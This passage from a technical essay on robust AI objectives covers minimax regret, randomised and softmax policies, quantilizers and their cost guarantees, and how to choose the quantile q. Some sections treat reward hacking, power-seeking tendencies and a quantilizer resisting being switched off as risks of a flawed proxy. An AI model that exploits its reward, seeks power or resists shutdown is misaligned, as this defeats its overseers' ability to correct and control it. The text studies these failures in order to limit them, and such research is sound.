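Regan and Boutilier compute such policies by alternating between two optimisations. One finds the best policy against a short list of possible rewards and rival policies. The other searches for the reward and rival that maximise that policy's regret, and adds them to the list. The process stops when the search finds nothing worse. Because the first step works with visit counts, it can return a stochastic policy. They then use the result to choose questions for the user, such as whether the reward for a certain action is at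 least some amount. Each answer narrows the set of possible rewards, and in their experiments they reached near-optimal policies without specifying the whole reward precisely. Designers who can ask such questions may therefore get better results by learning about the flaw than by hedging against it.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, consider another alternative to mixing, for cases where the uncertainty will end shortly before the system acts. A rescue team, for example, may have to train for several possible layouts of a disaster area but will learn the real one before setting out. It can prepare a small set of policies and then use the one that fits best. Across their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any further policy, and often brought it close to zero. In the five-option example,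 a system that has prepared both A and B and will learn where the flaw is has no regret, because it can use B if A is flawed and A otherwise. Designers seldom learn how a proxy is flawed before the system acts, so this approach suits those who expect an audit or a trial to reveal the true reward before deployment.

Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, mainly to keep the computation manageable, and acknowledge that stochastic ones may do better on some problems. They prove that their problem is NP-hard even with a single policy, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their problems can include uncertainty about how the environment behaves as well as about rewards. If only the reward is uncertain, the possible rewards form a finite list, and the policy may be stochastic, then minimising maximum regret over visit counts is a linear program, which standard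 software solves efficiently. Allowing randomness can therefore make a good policy easier to find as well as improve its guarantee.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that minimax regret generally requires stochastic policies. They then solve a version in which the adversary reacts to each action after it is chosen, where deterministic policies are enough. They claim that the two versions are equivalent if the errors for different states and actions are independent. The two-option example contradicts this when policies may be stochastic. The even mix has a regret of 2δ against an adversary who reacts, because that adversary can always make the drawn option bad and the other good, but at most δ against one who must commit before the draw. The equivalence does hold in this example if the policy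 must be deterministic.

### What robust optimisation adds

Researchers in robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under the worst plausible conditions, have asked more generally when randomising helps. Pricing is a convenient test case. Suppose a seller can charge 1 or 2, and the buyer will pay either at most 1 or at most 2, but the seller doesn't know which. The seller wants to guarantee the largest possible share of the revenue they could earn if they knew the buyer's limit. A price of 1 earns all of that revenue from the low buyer and half of it from the high one, while a price of 2 earns nothing from the low buyer, so the best fixed price guarantees a share of 1/2. Charging 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 otherwise guarantees an average share of 2/3, because it earns on average 2/3 of the possible 1 from the low buyer and 4/3 of the possible 2 from the high one.

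The best pricing policy again depends on the standard. If the seller cares about the amount of money rather than the share, always charging 1 guarantees revenue of 1, and any mixture guarantees less.

Giannakopoulos, Poças and Tsigonias-Dimitriadis (2019), in *Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information*, show how large the gap between fixed and random prices can become. Their seller knows only the average of what buyers would pay and an upper limit on its standard deviation. Let r be that limit divided by the average. In the worst case, a fully informed seller earns about 1 + 4r² times as much as the best fixed price would earn, but only about 1 + ln(1 + r²) times as much as a suitable random price would. For r = 3, the ratio is 37 for the fixed price and 3.3 for the random one. Fixed prices do so badly because a price slightly above what a buyer would pay earns nothing.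 A proxy with sudden, severe flaws creates a similar risk, although the proof is about sales.

Guan and Mišić (2023), in *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, study a firm that sets prices for several products and does not know exactly how demand will respond. They find several conditions under which randomising cannot raise worst-case revenue:

- **The firm can average its options.** If every average of two allowed price lists is also allowed, and every possible revenue function is concave (it curves downwards, so that an average of prices earns at least the average of their revenues), one fixed price list is enough.
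- **The game has a saddle point.** This is a fixed choice and a worst case such that neither the firm nor the adversary would gain by switching while the other stayed put.
- **Some belief makes every option look poor.** With finitely many options, randomising fails to help exactly when some probability distribution over the uncertain conditions brings the expected value of every option down to the best fixed guarantee or below.

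Averaging two options can be better than randomising between them. Suppose a thermostat's ideal setting is either 18 or 22 degrees, and the loss is the square of the distance from the ideal. A coin toss between 18 and 22 has an average loss of 8, while a fixed setting of 20 has a loss of 4 either way. Designers who are unsure about a speed, a dose or a spending level can often compromise like this. They usually cannot average two written answers or two routes around an obstacle, so randomising may help more in those cases.

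The condition for finitely many options confirms the results for the five-option example, where the best fixed guarantee is 3.5, from E. To bring A and B down to 3.5, a belief would have to give them flaw probabilities of 0.8 and 0.73. These add up to more than 1, which is impossible with only one flaw, so randomising must help. With three flaws, the probabilities can add up to 3. Bringing all four other options down to 3.5 requires a total of only 2.8, so randomising no longer helps.

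Guan and Mišić regard conditions like these as restrictive and expect most robust pricing problems to benefit from randomising. In instances based on grocery sales data, random prices raised worst-case revenue by as much as 92 per cent over the best fixed prices. When they tested prices on new data, random prices earned more than robust fixed prices under one demand model and about the same under another. The test on new data is more relevant to a designer who wants good actual results, because the 92 per cent gain is calculated as if the worst case in the chosen set comes true.

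They also show that the best mixture need not contain many price lists. If the conditions depend on M uncertain numbers, which may take any values in a convex set, and revenue is convex in those numbers, M + 1 price lists are enough. This supports using a small, carefully chosen mixture, but not spreading probability over every option. A firm can use such a mixture without tossing coins, for example by charging different prices in different regions in fixed proportions. A system that makes many similar choices could divide them in the same way, as long as the adversary cannot tell which choices get which option.

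### How a penalty acts as an adversary

The KL penalty that produces softmax policies equals the damage that a particular adversary could do.

Let the adversary reduce the reward of each option a by Δ(a), so that the true reward is R̃(a) − Δ(a). A negative Δ(a) is an increase. Suppose the adversary may choose any reductions that satisfy

Σₐ D(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1,

where D is the base distribution. In words, the average of exp(Δ/τ) under the base distribution must not exceed 1. To find the most damaging choice, define Q(a) = D(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ), so that Δ(a) = τ log(Q(a)/D(a)). The policy's expected loss is then

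Σₐ π(a) Δ(a) = τ KL(π‖D) − τ KL(π‖Q).

The last KL term cannot be negative, because the condition says that Q adds up to at most 1. The loss is therefore at most τ KL(π‖D). It reaches that amount when Q equals π, which means that Δ(a) = τ log(π(a)/D(a)). So for every policy,

J̃(π) − τ KL(π‖D) = min over allowed Δ of Σₐ π(a)(R̃(a) − Δ(a)).

Maximising the left side gives the softmax policy, so the softmax policy is also the minimax policy against this adversary. The worst reductions depend on the density ratio. An option ten times likelier under the policy than under the base distribution loses τ log 10, or about 2.3τ.

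The table applies this to the five options, with a uniform base distribution and τ = 1.

| Option | Proxy score | Softmax probability | Adversary's reduction | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 9.18 |
| B | 9.5 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 9.18 |
| C | 9 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 9.18 |
| D | 8.5 | 0.10 | −0.68 | 9.18 |
| E | 4 | 0.001 | −5.18 | 9.18 |

After the adversary's move, all the options are worth the same. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) identifies this as the indifference condition of game theory. Against the adversary's best strategy, a player who mixes several choices gains nothing by preferring one of them. The guarantee of 9.18 holds for every set of errors that satisfies the condition.

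Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a theorem of this kind for training with an entropy bonus. They assume that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action some probability in every state. The expected reward plus the entropy bonus then equals the policy's lowest expected reward over a set of similar reward functions. This set depends on the policy because it weights the errors in each state by how often the policy visits that state. The adversary can therefore choose the errors knowing where the policy tends to go, but not knowing its individual random draws.

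Brekelmans and colleagues point out that in the entropy version, the adversary has to raise every reward when there are two or more options. This version has no base distribution, so the condition becomes Σₐ exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1, a sum instead of an average, and every term has to be below 1. In the five-option example at τ = 1, the entropy objective is 10.79, which is higher than the proxy score of any option and so gives no guarantee against an overrated one. Eysenbach and Levine themselves state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it trains on.

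Brekelmans and colleagues resolve this by using KL divergence from a uniform base distribution. The two objectives differ only by the constant τ log n for n options, so the policy stays the same, but the adversary can now lower some rewards. The change also reverses Eysenbach and Levine's earlier suggestion that more regularisation might reduce robustness. With KL divergence, a higher τ always allows a larger set of errors but lowers the value the policy guarantees. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to a wider family of penalties, including some whose best policies give certain options zero probability.

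*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows even more generally that maximising any objective that is concave in the visit counts is equivalent to solving a problem with an adversarial reward, where the adversary is penalised for moving away from the original reward. The resulting policy is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the reward the adversary chooses. Almost any sensible penalty therefore corresponds to some adversary, which makes the equivalence mathematically useful but weakens it as an argument for any particular penalty. A designer still has to show that the adversary's changes to the reward resemble the errors the proxy is likely to make.

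### Does the adversary resemble a real proxy error?

The five-option example does not meet this condition. If A is flawed, the proxy overrates A by 8 and the other options by 0.5, so at τ = 1 the average of exp(Δ) is about 598, above the maximum of 1. The guarantee of 9.18 therefore does not apply, and the softmax policy's true value is 5.63.

A higher temperature would not bring this flaw into the set. If the proxy overrates every option, every Δ(a) is positive, so every exp(Δ(a)/τ) is greater than 1 and the average exceeds 1 at any temperature. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the condition also implies that the average of Δ under the base distribution is at most zero. The guarantee therefore covers only proxies that do not, on average, overrate the base distribution's behaviour, and an adversary that lowers the reward of one option has to raise the reward of others.

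Brekelmans and colleagues show this balance in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it but raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. The balance has to hold in each state separately. Reward hacking typically has no such compensation, because a flaw that makes one strategy look excellent gives no reason to think that the alternatives are better than their scores.

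Designers can partly avoid this problem by subtracting a constant from the guarantee, which is equivalent to lowering every proxy score by the same amount. For the flaw in A at τ = 1, the smallest constant that satisfies the condition is 6.39, which reduces the guarantee from 9.18 to 2.79. This is a valid lower bound on the true value of 5.63, but it is less than E would earn for certain.

The set is more realistic when the overrated option is rare under the base distribution. Suppose an option has a base probability of 1 in 100 and τ = 1. The adversary can lower its reward by 2 while raising all the others by only 0.07. Lowering it by 4 requires raising the others by 0.78. The option's reward can never fall by more than log 100, or about 4.6, however much the others rise. In general the limit is τ log(1/D(a)), which is larger for rarer options. This fits the worry that a reward model is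 least reliable on outputs unlike those that people have judged, but only if the proxy's errors grow roughly logarithmically with rarity, and the duality theorems are no evidence that they do.

Starting from the errors that designers fear and then working out the penalty would be more direct. Brekelmans and colleagues credit Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) with a general method for this. The penalty is the largest expected loss that the adversary can inflict on a policy, so it is easy to find by hand for simple sets of errors. The table shows how much the answer can change.

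| Errors the adversary may choose | Resulting penalty on the policy | Best policy for the five options |
|---|---|---|
| Each score too high by up to 8, independently | 8, whatever the policy | Always A |
| All scores 0.5 too high, and one of A to D by a further 7.5 | 0.5 plus 7.5 times the highest probability given to any of A to D | Uniform draw over A to D |
| Average of exp(Δ/τ) under the base distribution at most 1 | τ times the KL divergence | Softmax |

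The middle row shows why a softmax policy is poorly suited to a single hidden flaw. At τ = 1 the policy chooses A with probability 0.45, so a flaw there reduces expected true value much more than it would under the uniform draw. A quantilizer suits another kind of adversary, one that can cause only a limited amount of expected harm under the base distribution.

All these results also require the adversary to commit before the draw. An adversary who sees the draw first can put the flaw in whichever option was drawn. The uniform draw over A to D then guarantees only the average of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which is 1.25, and always choosing E is again the best policy. In general, every random policy guarantees only the average of its options' separate guarantees against such an adversary, so no mixture beats the option with the best guarantee.

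A reward model's existing errors are fixed before the policy draws an answer, but a person who can query the same system repeatedly can react to each draw by asking again, and keep whichever answer suits them. If the policy draws uniformly from options A to D, someone looking for the flawed one has a 25 per cent chance of getting it on the first try and a 76 per cent chance of getting it at least once in five tries.

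## Guarantees from a trusted base distribution: quantilizers

Designers who cannot tell which high-scoring options are flawed may still know a source of behaviour that rarely does serious harm, such as people doing the same job by hand. A quantilizer samples only from the part of that source that scores well on the proxy. Jessica Taylor proved a limit on how much extra harm this selection can cause, whichever options are flawed.

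### Taylor's construction

As before, the quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution D and divides the kept probabilities by q. The table shows this for the five-option example with q = 0.2 and a base distribution in which people seldom choose A. Including all of option C would take the total kept probability past 0.2, so the quantilizer keeps only half of C's probability.

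| Option | Proxy score | Base probability | Probability kept | Quantilizer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| B | 9.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| C | 9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| D | 8.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The expected proxy score rises from 6.905 under the base distribution to 9.275.

Designers who can sample from the base distribution don't have to list every option. They can draw a thousand samples and pick at random from the ten with the highest scores, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.01 (best-of-n is a cruder approximation). They can also estimate the cut-off score and keep drawing until a sample exceeds it, which takes about 1/q draws on average. Building the selection into a trained model is harder. Carey notes that a system trained on the best demonstrations only approximates the quantilizer, so it may fall short of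 the theorems' guarantees. A contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### The cost guarantee

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and assume for now that no hidden cost is negative. The quantilizer gives each option above the cut-off a probability of exactly D(a)/q, and gives the option at the cut-off no more than that. Its expected hidden cost is therefore

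Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σₐ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σₐ D(a) c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. As MIRI summarises the result, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 costs at most 10 times as much as the base distribution in expectation, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much.

If A has a hidden cost of 7.5 and the other options have none, the base distribution's expected cost is 0.075 and the quantilizer's is 0.375, exactly five times as much. If C has the hidden cost instead, the expected cost rises from 1.5 to 3.75, well within the fivefold limit. If D has it, the quantilizer avoids the cost because it never chooses D.

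The same inequality limits the probability of a disaster. If the cost is 1 for options that cause the disaster and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If sampling from the base distribution causes the disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in ten thousand. A proxy optimiser would cause it every time if a disastrous option had the highest score.

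The proof makes no assumption about how large the costs are, how many options have them or whether they share a cause. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore holds even when one mistake affects all the top scorers, a case where drawing uniformly among them does not help. If a reward model overrates very long answers and people seldom write them, the quantilizer will seldom write them either.

When the designers know that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, they also have a lower bound on the quantilizer's true value:

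J(Q) ≥ J̃(Q) − k/q.

With k = 0.075 in the example, the quantilizer guarantees 9.275 − 0.375 = 8.9, while copying the base distribution guarantees 6.83. Always choosing A guarantees only 2.5, because the whole hidden cost could fall on A.

### Why no other rule with this guarantee scores higher

Taylor also proved that, among all policies with the same cost guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy value. The guarantee is that, for every non-negative cost function, the expected cost of a policy π is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution D. For a cost function that assigns 1 to a single option a and 0 to the rest, this requires π(a) ≤ D(a)/q. The same argument applies to each option, so any policy with the guarantee must obey the same cap as the quantilizer.

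The policy with the highest proxy value under the cap is a quantilizer. If a policy gives some probability to one option while a higher-scoring option is still below its cap, moving probability to the higher-scoring one raises proxy value without breaking the cap. The best policy therefore fills the caps from the top of the ranking downwards, as a quantilizer does.

A softmax policy also has a cost guarantee, set by its highest density ratio relative to the base distribution. With a uniform base distribution and τ = 1, that ratio is highest for A, which the policy chooses about 2.27 times as often as the base distribution does, so it can multiply hidden costs by at most about 2.27. A quantilizer with the same limit (q = 0.44) has a higher proxy value, 9.68 compared with 9.54 for the softmax policy.

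A policy that might choose something the base distribution never produces has no guarantee, because the base distribution's average cost contains no information about that option. When options vary continuously, as steering angles do, each exact option typically has a base probability of zero, so no deterministic policy has a guarantee. Carey points out that this also applies to methods that add a bonus for imitating people to the proxy reward and then take the highest-scoring action. The bonus may move that action closer to human behaviour, but the policy still puts all its probability on one action.

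### What the base distribution has to supply

Selection by proxy score makes rare good options and rare bad options more likely by the same factor. Suppose useful plans have total probability u under the base distribution, harmful plans have total probability h, and both score above everything else. If q is at least u + h, the quantilizer chooses a useful plan with probability u/q and a harmful one with probability h/q, so the ratio of harmful to useful stays at h/u.

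If one human plan in a thousand is useful and one in a million is harmful, a quantilizer with q of about 0.001 selects a useful plan nearly every time and a harmful one about 0.1 per cent of the time. If useful plans are also one in a million, a quantilizer with q of two in a million selects a useful plan half the time and a harmful one the other half. A quantilizer can therefore reliably match excellent human performance, but it offers little protection when the search is for plans that people would almost never produce.

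The value of q can also be too low or too high. In the next table, one plan in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the proxy, scoring 10 but with a hidden cost of 1,000. One in 100 is a skilled plan that scores 8, and the rest are ordinary plans that score 3. Skilled and ordinary plans have no hidden cost.

| q | Chance of an exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.001% | 3.05 | 3.04 |
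| 0.1 | 0.01% | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 8.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 8.02 | −1.98 |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 10 | −990 |

At q = 0.1 most of the kept plans are still mediocre, while at q = 0.001 the exploits outweigh the skilled plans. If there were no skilled plans, only harmful plans would score well on the proxy, so no value of q would do much better than imitation and the designers would need a better proxy.

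Keeping every plan within a fixed margin of the top score, as in the near-optimal region, avoids mediocre plans, but which plans are kept depends on the top score. In this example, a margin of 2 keeps the skilled plans and earns about 7, whereas a margin of 1 keeps only the exploits. Designers can make a safe choice more likely by setting tasks where safe plans are sure to reach the top score. For example, they could ask a machine to make one paperclip, give it wire and suitable tools, and cap the score at 1. They can then foresee that an ordinary plan will succeed, and many slight variations of it should too.

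The base distribution can be hard to specify. An accurate model of one person in one exact situation may predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A distribution over many people's actions gives it more choice, but includes the actions of careless and malicious people. A uniform distribution over a list of plans makes a plan listed in a hundred trivial variations a hundred times as likely as a plan listed once. A distribution learned from behaviour avoids this because the variations split the probability that people choose that plan.

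### When imitation or maximisation has the better guarantee

So far we have assumed that hidden costs are never negative, which means the proxy can overrate an option but never underrate it. Carey drops that assumption and asks which policy then has the best worst case. He still assumes that the proxy overrates the base distribution by at most k on average, but underestimates can now offset overestimates in that average. He reasons that a teacher may leave something out of the stated reward but should then show it in the demonstrations.

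| How far the true reward can be from the proxy | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Any distance below, never above | Quantilizer with a suitable q | J̃(Q) − k/q |
| At most c below, any distance above | Proxy optimiser or imitation | The higher of max R̃ − c and J̃(D) − k |
| Any distance below or above | Imitation | J̃(D) − k |

Even small underestimates of the true reward weaken the first guarantee. If the true reward can exceed the proxy by up to b, the discarded options may be better than their scores, so the kept options can have larger hidden costs without changing the average under the base distribution. Carey's extension of Taylor's theorem subtracts a further b(1 − q)/q from the guarantee. With b = 0.1, this is 0.9 at q = 0.1 but 9.9 at q = 0.01.

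If no option can be worse than its score by more than c, the proxy optimiser guarantees at least the highest score minus c. Choosing lower-scoring options cannot improve that guarantee unless the policy is close enough to the base distribution for the limit k to protect it. In the five-option example with c = 2 and k = 0.1, the proxy optimiser guarantees 8 and imitation about 6.8. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 guarantees 7.275, because the adversary can make A, B and C each lose 2 and make D and E better to compensate.

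More generally, any policy is a mixture of the base distribution and a second distribution. The adversary can take c from the second distribution while leaving the base distribution's average at its limit. The policy's guarantee is then a weighted average of imitation's guarantee and a value no higher than the proxy optimiser's, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. Carey's theorem as printed is that it cannot exceed either of them, which is stronger than his proof supports.

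If errors can be of any size in both directions, even a slight departure from the base distribution removes the guarantee. The adversary can give an extremely low true value to an option that the policy chooses more often than people do, and an extremely high one to an option that it chooses less often. The base distribution's average then stays the same, while the policy's value can fall without limit.

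This last case is probably the most realistic one for a system acting autonomously in the world, since its actions can have large consequences of both kinds that nobody scored. Quantilizing is more promising for a limited task where doing moderately better than people is enough. The designers must be able to capture everything that matters in the proxy or the demonstrations, and selecting for high scores must not remove rare but very large benefits. The proxy scores must also vary enough for selection to be worthwhile. Carey's theorems rank guarantees rather than typical results, and in his experiments quantilizers outperformed full optimisation even in environments where the theory did not guarantee this.

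### Repeated decisions

The 1/q limit applies to a single draw. If a system makes a separate draw at each of six steps with q = 0.1, each action can be 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so a sequence of six actions can be a million times as likely. Suppose people take a risky shortcut one time in ten, and a disaster happens only if someone takes it at all six steps. Under the base distribution, the disaster happens once in a million sequences. If the shortcut always has the highest proxy score, the quantilizer takes it every time and the disaster is certain.

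MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Separate draws are safe in one case she identified, when the decisions form a series of independent games and both the proxy reward and the hidden cost are sums over those games. The guarantee then applies to each game separately, so the total expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. If each shortcut does one unit of harm on its own, the expected harm over six steps rises tenfold, from 0.6 to 6. The guarantee fails when the harm depends on a combination of steps, or when one mistake affects many decisions together, as a flawed trading rule might if a system used it every day.

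The system can also quantilize over whole plans instead of single actions. With a q of 0.1, the disastrous sequence is then at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, or one in 100,000. In exchange for this guarantee, the system gives up a good deal of proxy value. If each shortcut scores 1 and every other action scores 0, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Method over six steps | Highest density ratio for a whole sequence | Expected proxy score |
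|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 0.60 |
| Separate draws, q = 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 6.00 |
| Separate draws, q = 0.68 | 10 | 0.88 |
| One draw over whole plans, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.17 |

Separate draws can also keep the overall ratio to ten, with a q of about 0.68 at each step, but they gain much less than a single draw over whole plans. The system can still sample from the whole-plan quantilizer one action at a time, drawing the first action with the probability the quantilizer gives it and each later action conditional on the earlier ones. This preserves the guarantee if the conditional probabilities are exact, but a practical system would have to approximate them, and the errors could accumulate.

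For a Markov decision process, quantilization can instead limit how often the system visits each state. Let σ be the base policy and Z_π(s) the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s. Each state has a hidden penalty that is never negative, and the penalties average at most k over the base policy's visits. The adversary does most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state where Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) is highest, so the policy guarantees an average true reward of

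Σₛ Z_π(s) R̃(s) − k maxₛ [Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)].

The best policy maximises this expression. The environment limits which combinations of visits are possible, so this policy does not simply select a top fraction. If rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, the best policy can choose actions using only the current state, as in ordinary planning, but it may have to randomise. Which policy is best can also depend on the starting state, because the ratios do. Linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time, so computing it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

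This version handles the six-step disaster if the disaster is its own state. The base policy reaches that state a million times less often than a policy that always takes the shortcut, so the formula subtracts k times a million from the shortcut policy's guarantee. The method assumes that the model of the environment is accurate and that hidden penalties add up state by state. If harm depends on the history, each state's description has to include the relevant history.

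### Choosing q

If the designers know k and can tolerate an expected hidden cost of at most C, they can set q = k/C. For example, if a harm has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution and the designers can tolerate a probability of one in ten thousand, they can set q = 0.01.

They can also choose the q that maximises the guaranteed true value, J̃(Q) − k/q. Lowering q raises the first term and makes the second more costly. If many options have proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 under the base distribution, the guarantee is

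10 − 5q − k/q, which is highest at q = √(k/5) for k up to 5.

For k = 0.05, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 9, while imitation guarantees 4.95. Designers who underestimated k by a factor of 100 would choose q = 0.01, and those who overestimated it by the same factor would choose imitation. Either error would reduce the guarantee to 4.95. In general, the best q is larger when the proxy scores are similar, because there is less to gain from selection, and imitation is best when the scores are all the same.

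Finding k is harder, because harm that is rare enough to be acceptable is also too rare to measure easily. To be 95 per cent confident that the base distribution causes a given harm at most one time in a million, designers would need to check about three million independent samples and find that harm in none of them.

Machine-learning researchers use a similar quantity, called a generalisation bound, which limits a model's average error on new cases from a given distribution. Designers can estimate one by comparing the proxy with careful judgements of true value on cases they did not use in training. If the average absolute error under the base distribution is at most k, the policy with the best guarantee is again a quantilizer, and its lower bound is J̃(Q) − k/q. Using absolute error also solves the problem in Carey's third case, because huge underestimates can no longer cancel out huge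 overestimates in the average.

A more detailed version replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution over each option's possible true values. The error measure is then the negative logarithm of the probability density that this distribution gives to the actual true value, which is large when the actual value is a surprise. Let B be an upper bound on the average surprise under the base distribution, and let L be a constant large enough that surprise plus L is never negative. The cost theorem then limits the average surprise under a policy whose highest density ratio is 1/q to

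(B + L)/q − L.

The designers consider every true reward function that satisfies this limit and choose the policy whose worst case across those functions is best. This policy is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes excludes the actions with the highest scores because their estimates are too uncertain.

The earlier objection that almost any penalty corresponds to some adversary has less force here, because the adversary's budget is an error that the designers can measure on real cases. But the measurement is valid only if those cases come from the same distribution that the quantilizer will use as its base. It also requires someone to judge true value correctly, and people may overlook the same flaws that the proxy fails to capture.

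Designers may also keep lowering q, because each small reduction improves performance and seems to add little risk. A measured bound gives them less freedom than a number chosen by feel, though the temptation remains. If they lower q only in proportion to k as the proxy improves, the limit k/q stays the same while the proxy value rises. The selection still favours overrated options to some extent.

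A system that learns from human feedback after deployment might become very confident about what people want and start optimising hard, or it might influence the ratings it receives. Fixing the reward estimate and its error bound before deployment prevents both, but the system then can't use new feedback to correct its mistakes.

### Quantilizers can still tend to seek power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that many ways of making decisions, including quantilizing, tend to favour power-seeking actions for most goals. Power-seeking actions here are those that lead to states from which the agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions. Staying alive and keeping options open usually have this effect.

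Their proof takes any assignment of utilities to outcomes and counts each way of swapping those utilities among the outcomes as a goal. If one set of choices contains n copies of another, there are at least n times as many goals for which the quantilizer is more likely to choose from the larger set as goals for which it is more likely to choose from the smaller. The proof assumes that the base distribution is uniform over a finite set of choices, each of which leads to certain outcomes with fixed probabilities. It also assumes that the swaps that produce the copies leave the whole set of choices unchanged.

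In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can be killed by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. With a uniform base distribution and q = 0.5, a quantilizer chooses the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the second best with probability 1/3. It is therefore more likely to die than to survive under the two assignments that rank death first, and more likely to survive under the other four. Most assignments favor survival because the player survives in two of the three outcomes.

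The tendency depends on the uniform base distribution. If the base distribution gave death a probability of 0.9 and each fruit 0.05, the same quantilizer would die with probability at least 0.8 under all six goals. The theorem also treats all the swapped goals as equally relevant, but designers choose goals deliberately. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

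MIRI is more optimistic because it has a base distribution of human actions in mind. If people would regard seizing control of resources as bizarre, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it, even when doing so would score well. A system that only has to reach a satisfactory score might build a maximiser to act for it, but MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely would. Designers could also penalise plans that gain much more power than the task needs.

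Neither argument covers power-seeking that is common among people, such as gathering money, allies and information. A quantilizer based on people may do a lot of this whenever it raises the proxy score. Moderate goals can also create a conflict, since a system that aims for only a moderate amount of something may still do better if nobody can switch it off. The cost guarantee ensures that a quantilizer rarely resists being switched off only if such resistance is rare enough in the base distribution. If people in the same position would resist one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 resists at most one time in ten thousand, but if they would resist one time in fifty, the theorem allows it to resist every time.

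## Bounds on the value given up by spreading

Designers who spread a system's choices need to know how much value they give up if nothing was wrong with the proxy optimiser. They can limit the loss of proxy value in advance, but limiting the loss of true value also requires an assumption about the proxy's errors.

### Drawing from the near-optimal region

A uniform draw over the near-optimal region gives up at most ε of proxy value, because every option in the region scores within ε of the top. Now suppose that no score is wrong by more than δ in either direction, and call the truly best option b. The proxy optimiser a\* then satisfies

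R(a\*) ≥ R̃(a\*) − δ ≥ R̃(b) − δ ≥ R(b) − 2δ.

The first and last steps use the error limit δ, and the middle step holds because a\* has the highest score. The draw's expected score is at most ε below that of a\*, so its expected true value is within ε + 2δ of the best.

The proxy optimiser therefore has the better guarantee, but not always the better worst case. When k options have identical scores, both guarantees are 2δ. The proxy optimiser's regret can reach 2δ, whereas the draw's regret is at most 2δ(1 − 1/k), as the minimax-regret calculation showed.

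A single δ also has to cover the worst error anywhere, even though overestimates within the region affect the draw only through their average. Suppose the region contains 100 options, the proxy overrates one of them by 50, and every other error is at most 1. The proxy optimiser might be the overrated option, so its regret is only guaranteed to be at most 51. The average overestimate in the region is at most 1.49, so the draw's regret is at most ε + 2.49. As with the worst-case guarantees, this advantage depends on severe flaws being rare within the region.

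In the five-option example with a flaw in A, ε is 1.5 and δ is 8. The guarantee for the draw allows a regret of up to 17.5, which is far more than the range of scores. The draw's actual regret is 2.125. A guarantee based on δ is useful only when every error is small, and then there is little reason to spread.

In a sequential problem, it matters how often the system draws. If it draws once among whole policies whose proxy values are within ε of the best, it still loses at most ε. If it instead draws at every step, among actions whose long-run proxy value is within ε of the best available, the losses add up. With a discount factor γ, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the total loss is at most

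ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 that is 100ε.

### The softmax bound

A softmax policy can choose any option, so its loss needs a different proof. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a), is zero for a fixed choice and at most log n for a random choice among n options. The softmax policy π_τ maximises expected score plus τ times entropy. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, verify this by noting that the objective equals a constant minus τ times the KL divergence of the policy from π_τ, so it is highest when the two policies are the same. Always choosing a\* has no entropy and cannot do better on this objective, which means that

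R̃(a\*) ≤ J̃(π_τ) + τH(π_τ) ≤ J̃(π_τ) + τ log n.

The softmax policy therefore loses at most τ log n of proxy value. With 1,000 options and τ = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.69.

In a sequential problem with discount factor γ, the same argument applies to the discounted sum of the entropies at each step. This sum is at most log n/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most τ log n/(1 − γ). For 1,000 actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 69, although the total reward at stake is also about 100 times as large as in a single step.

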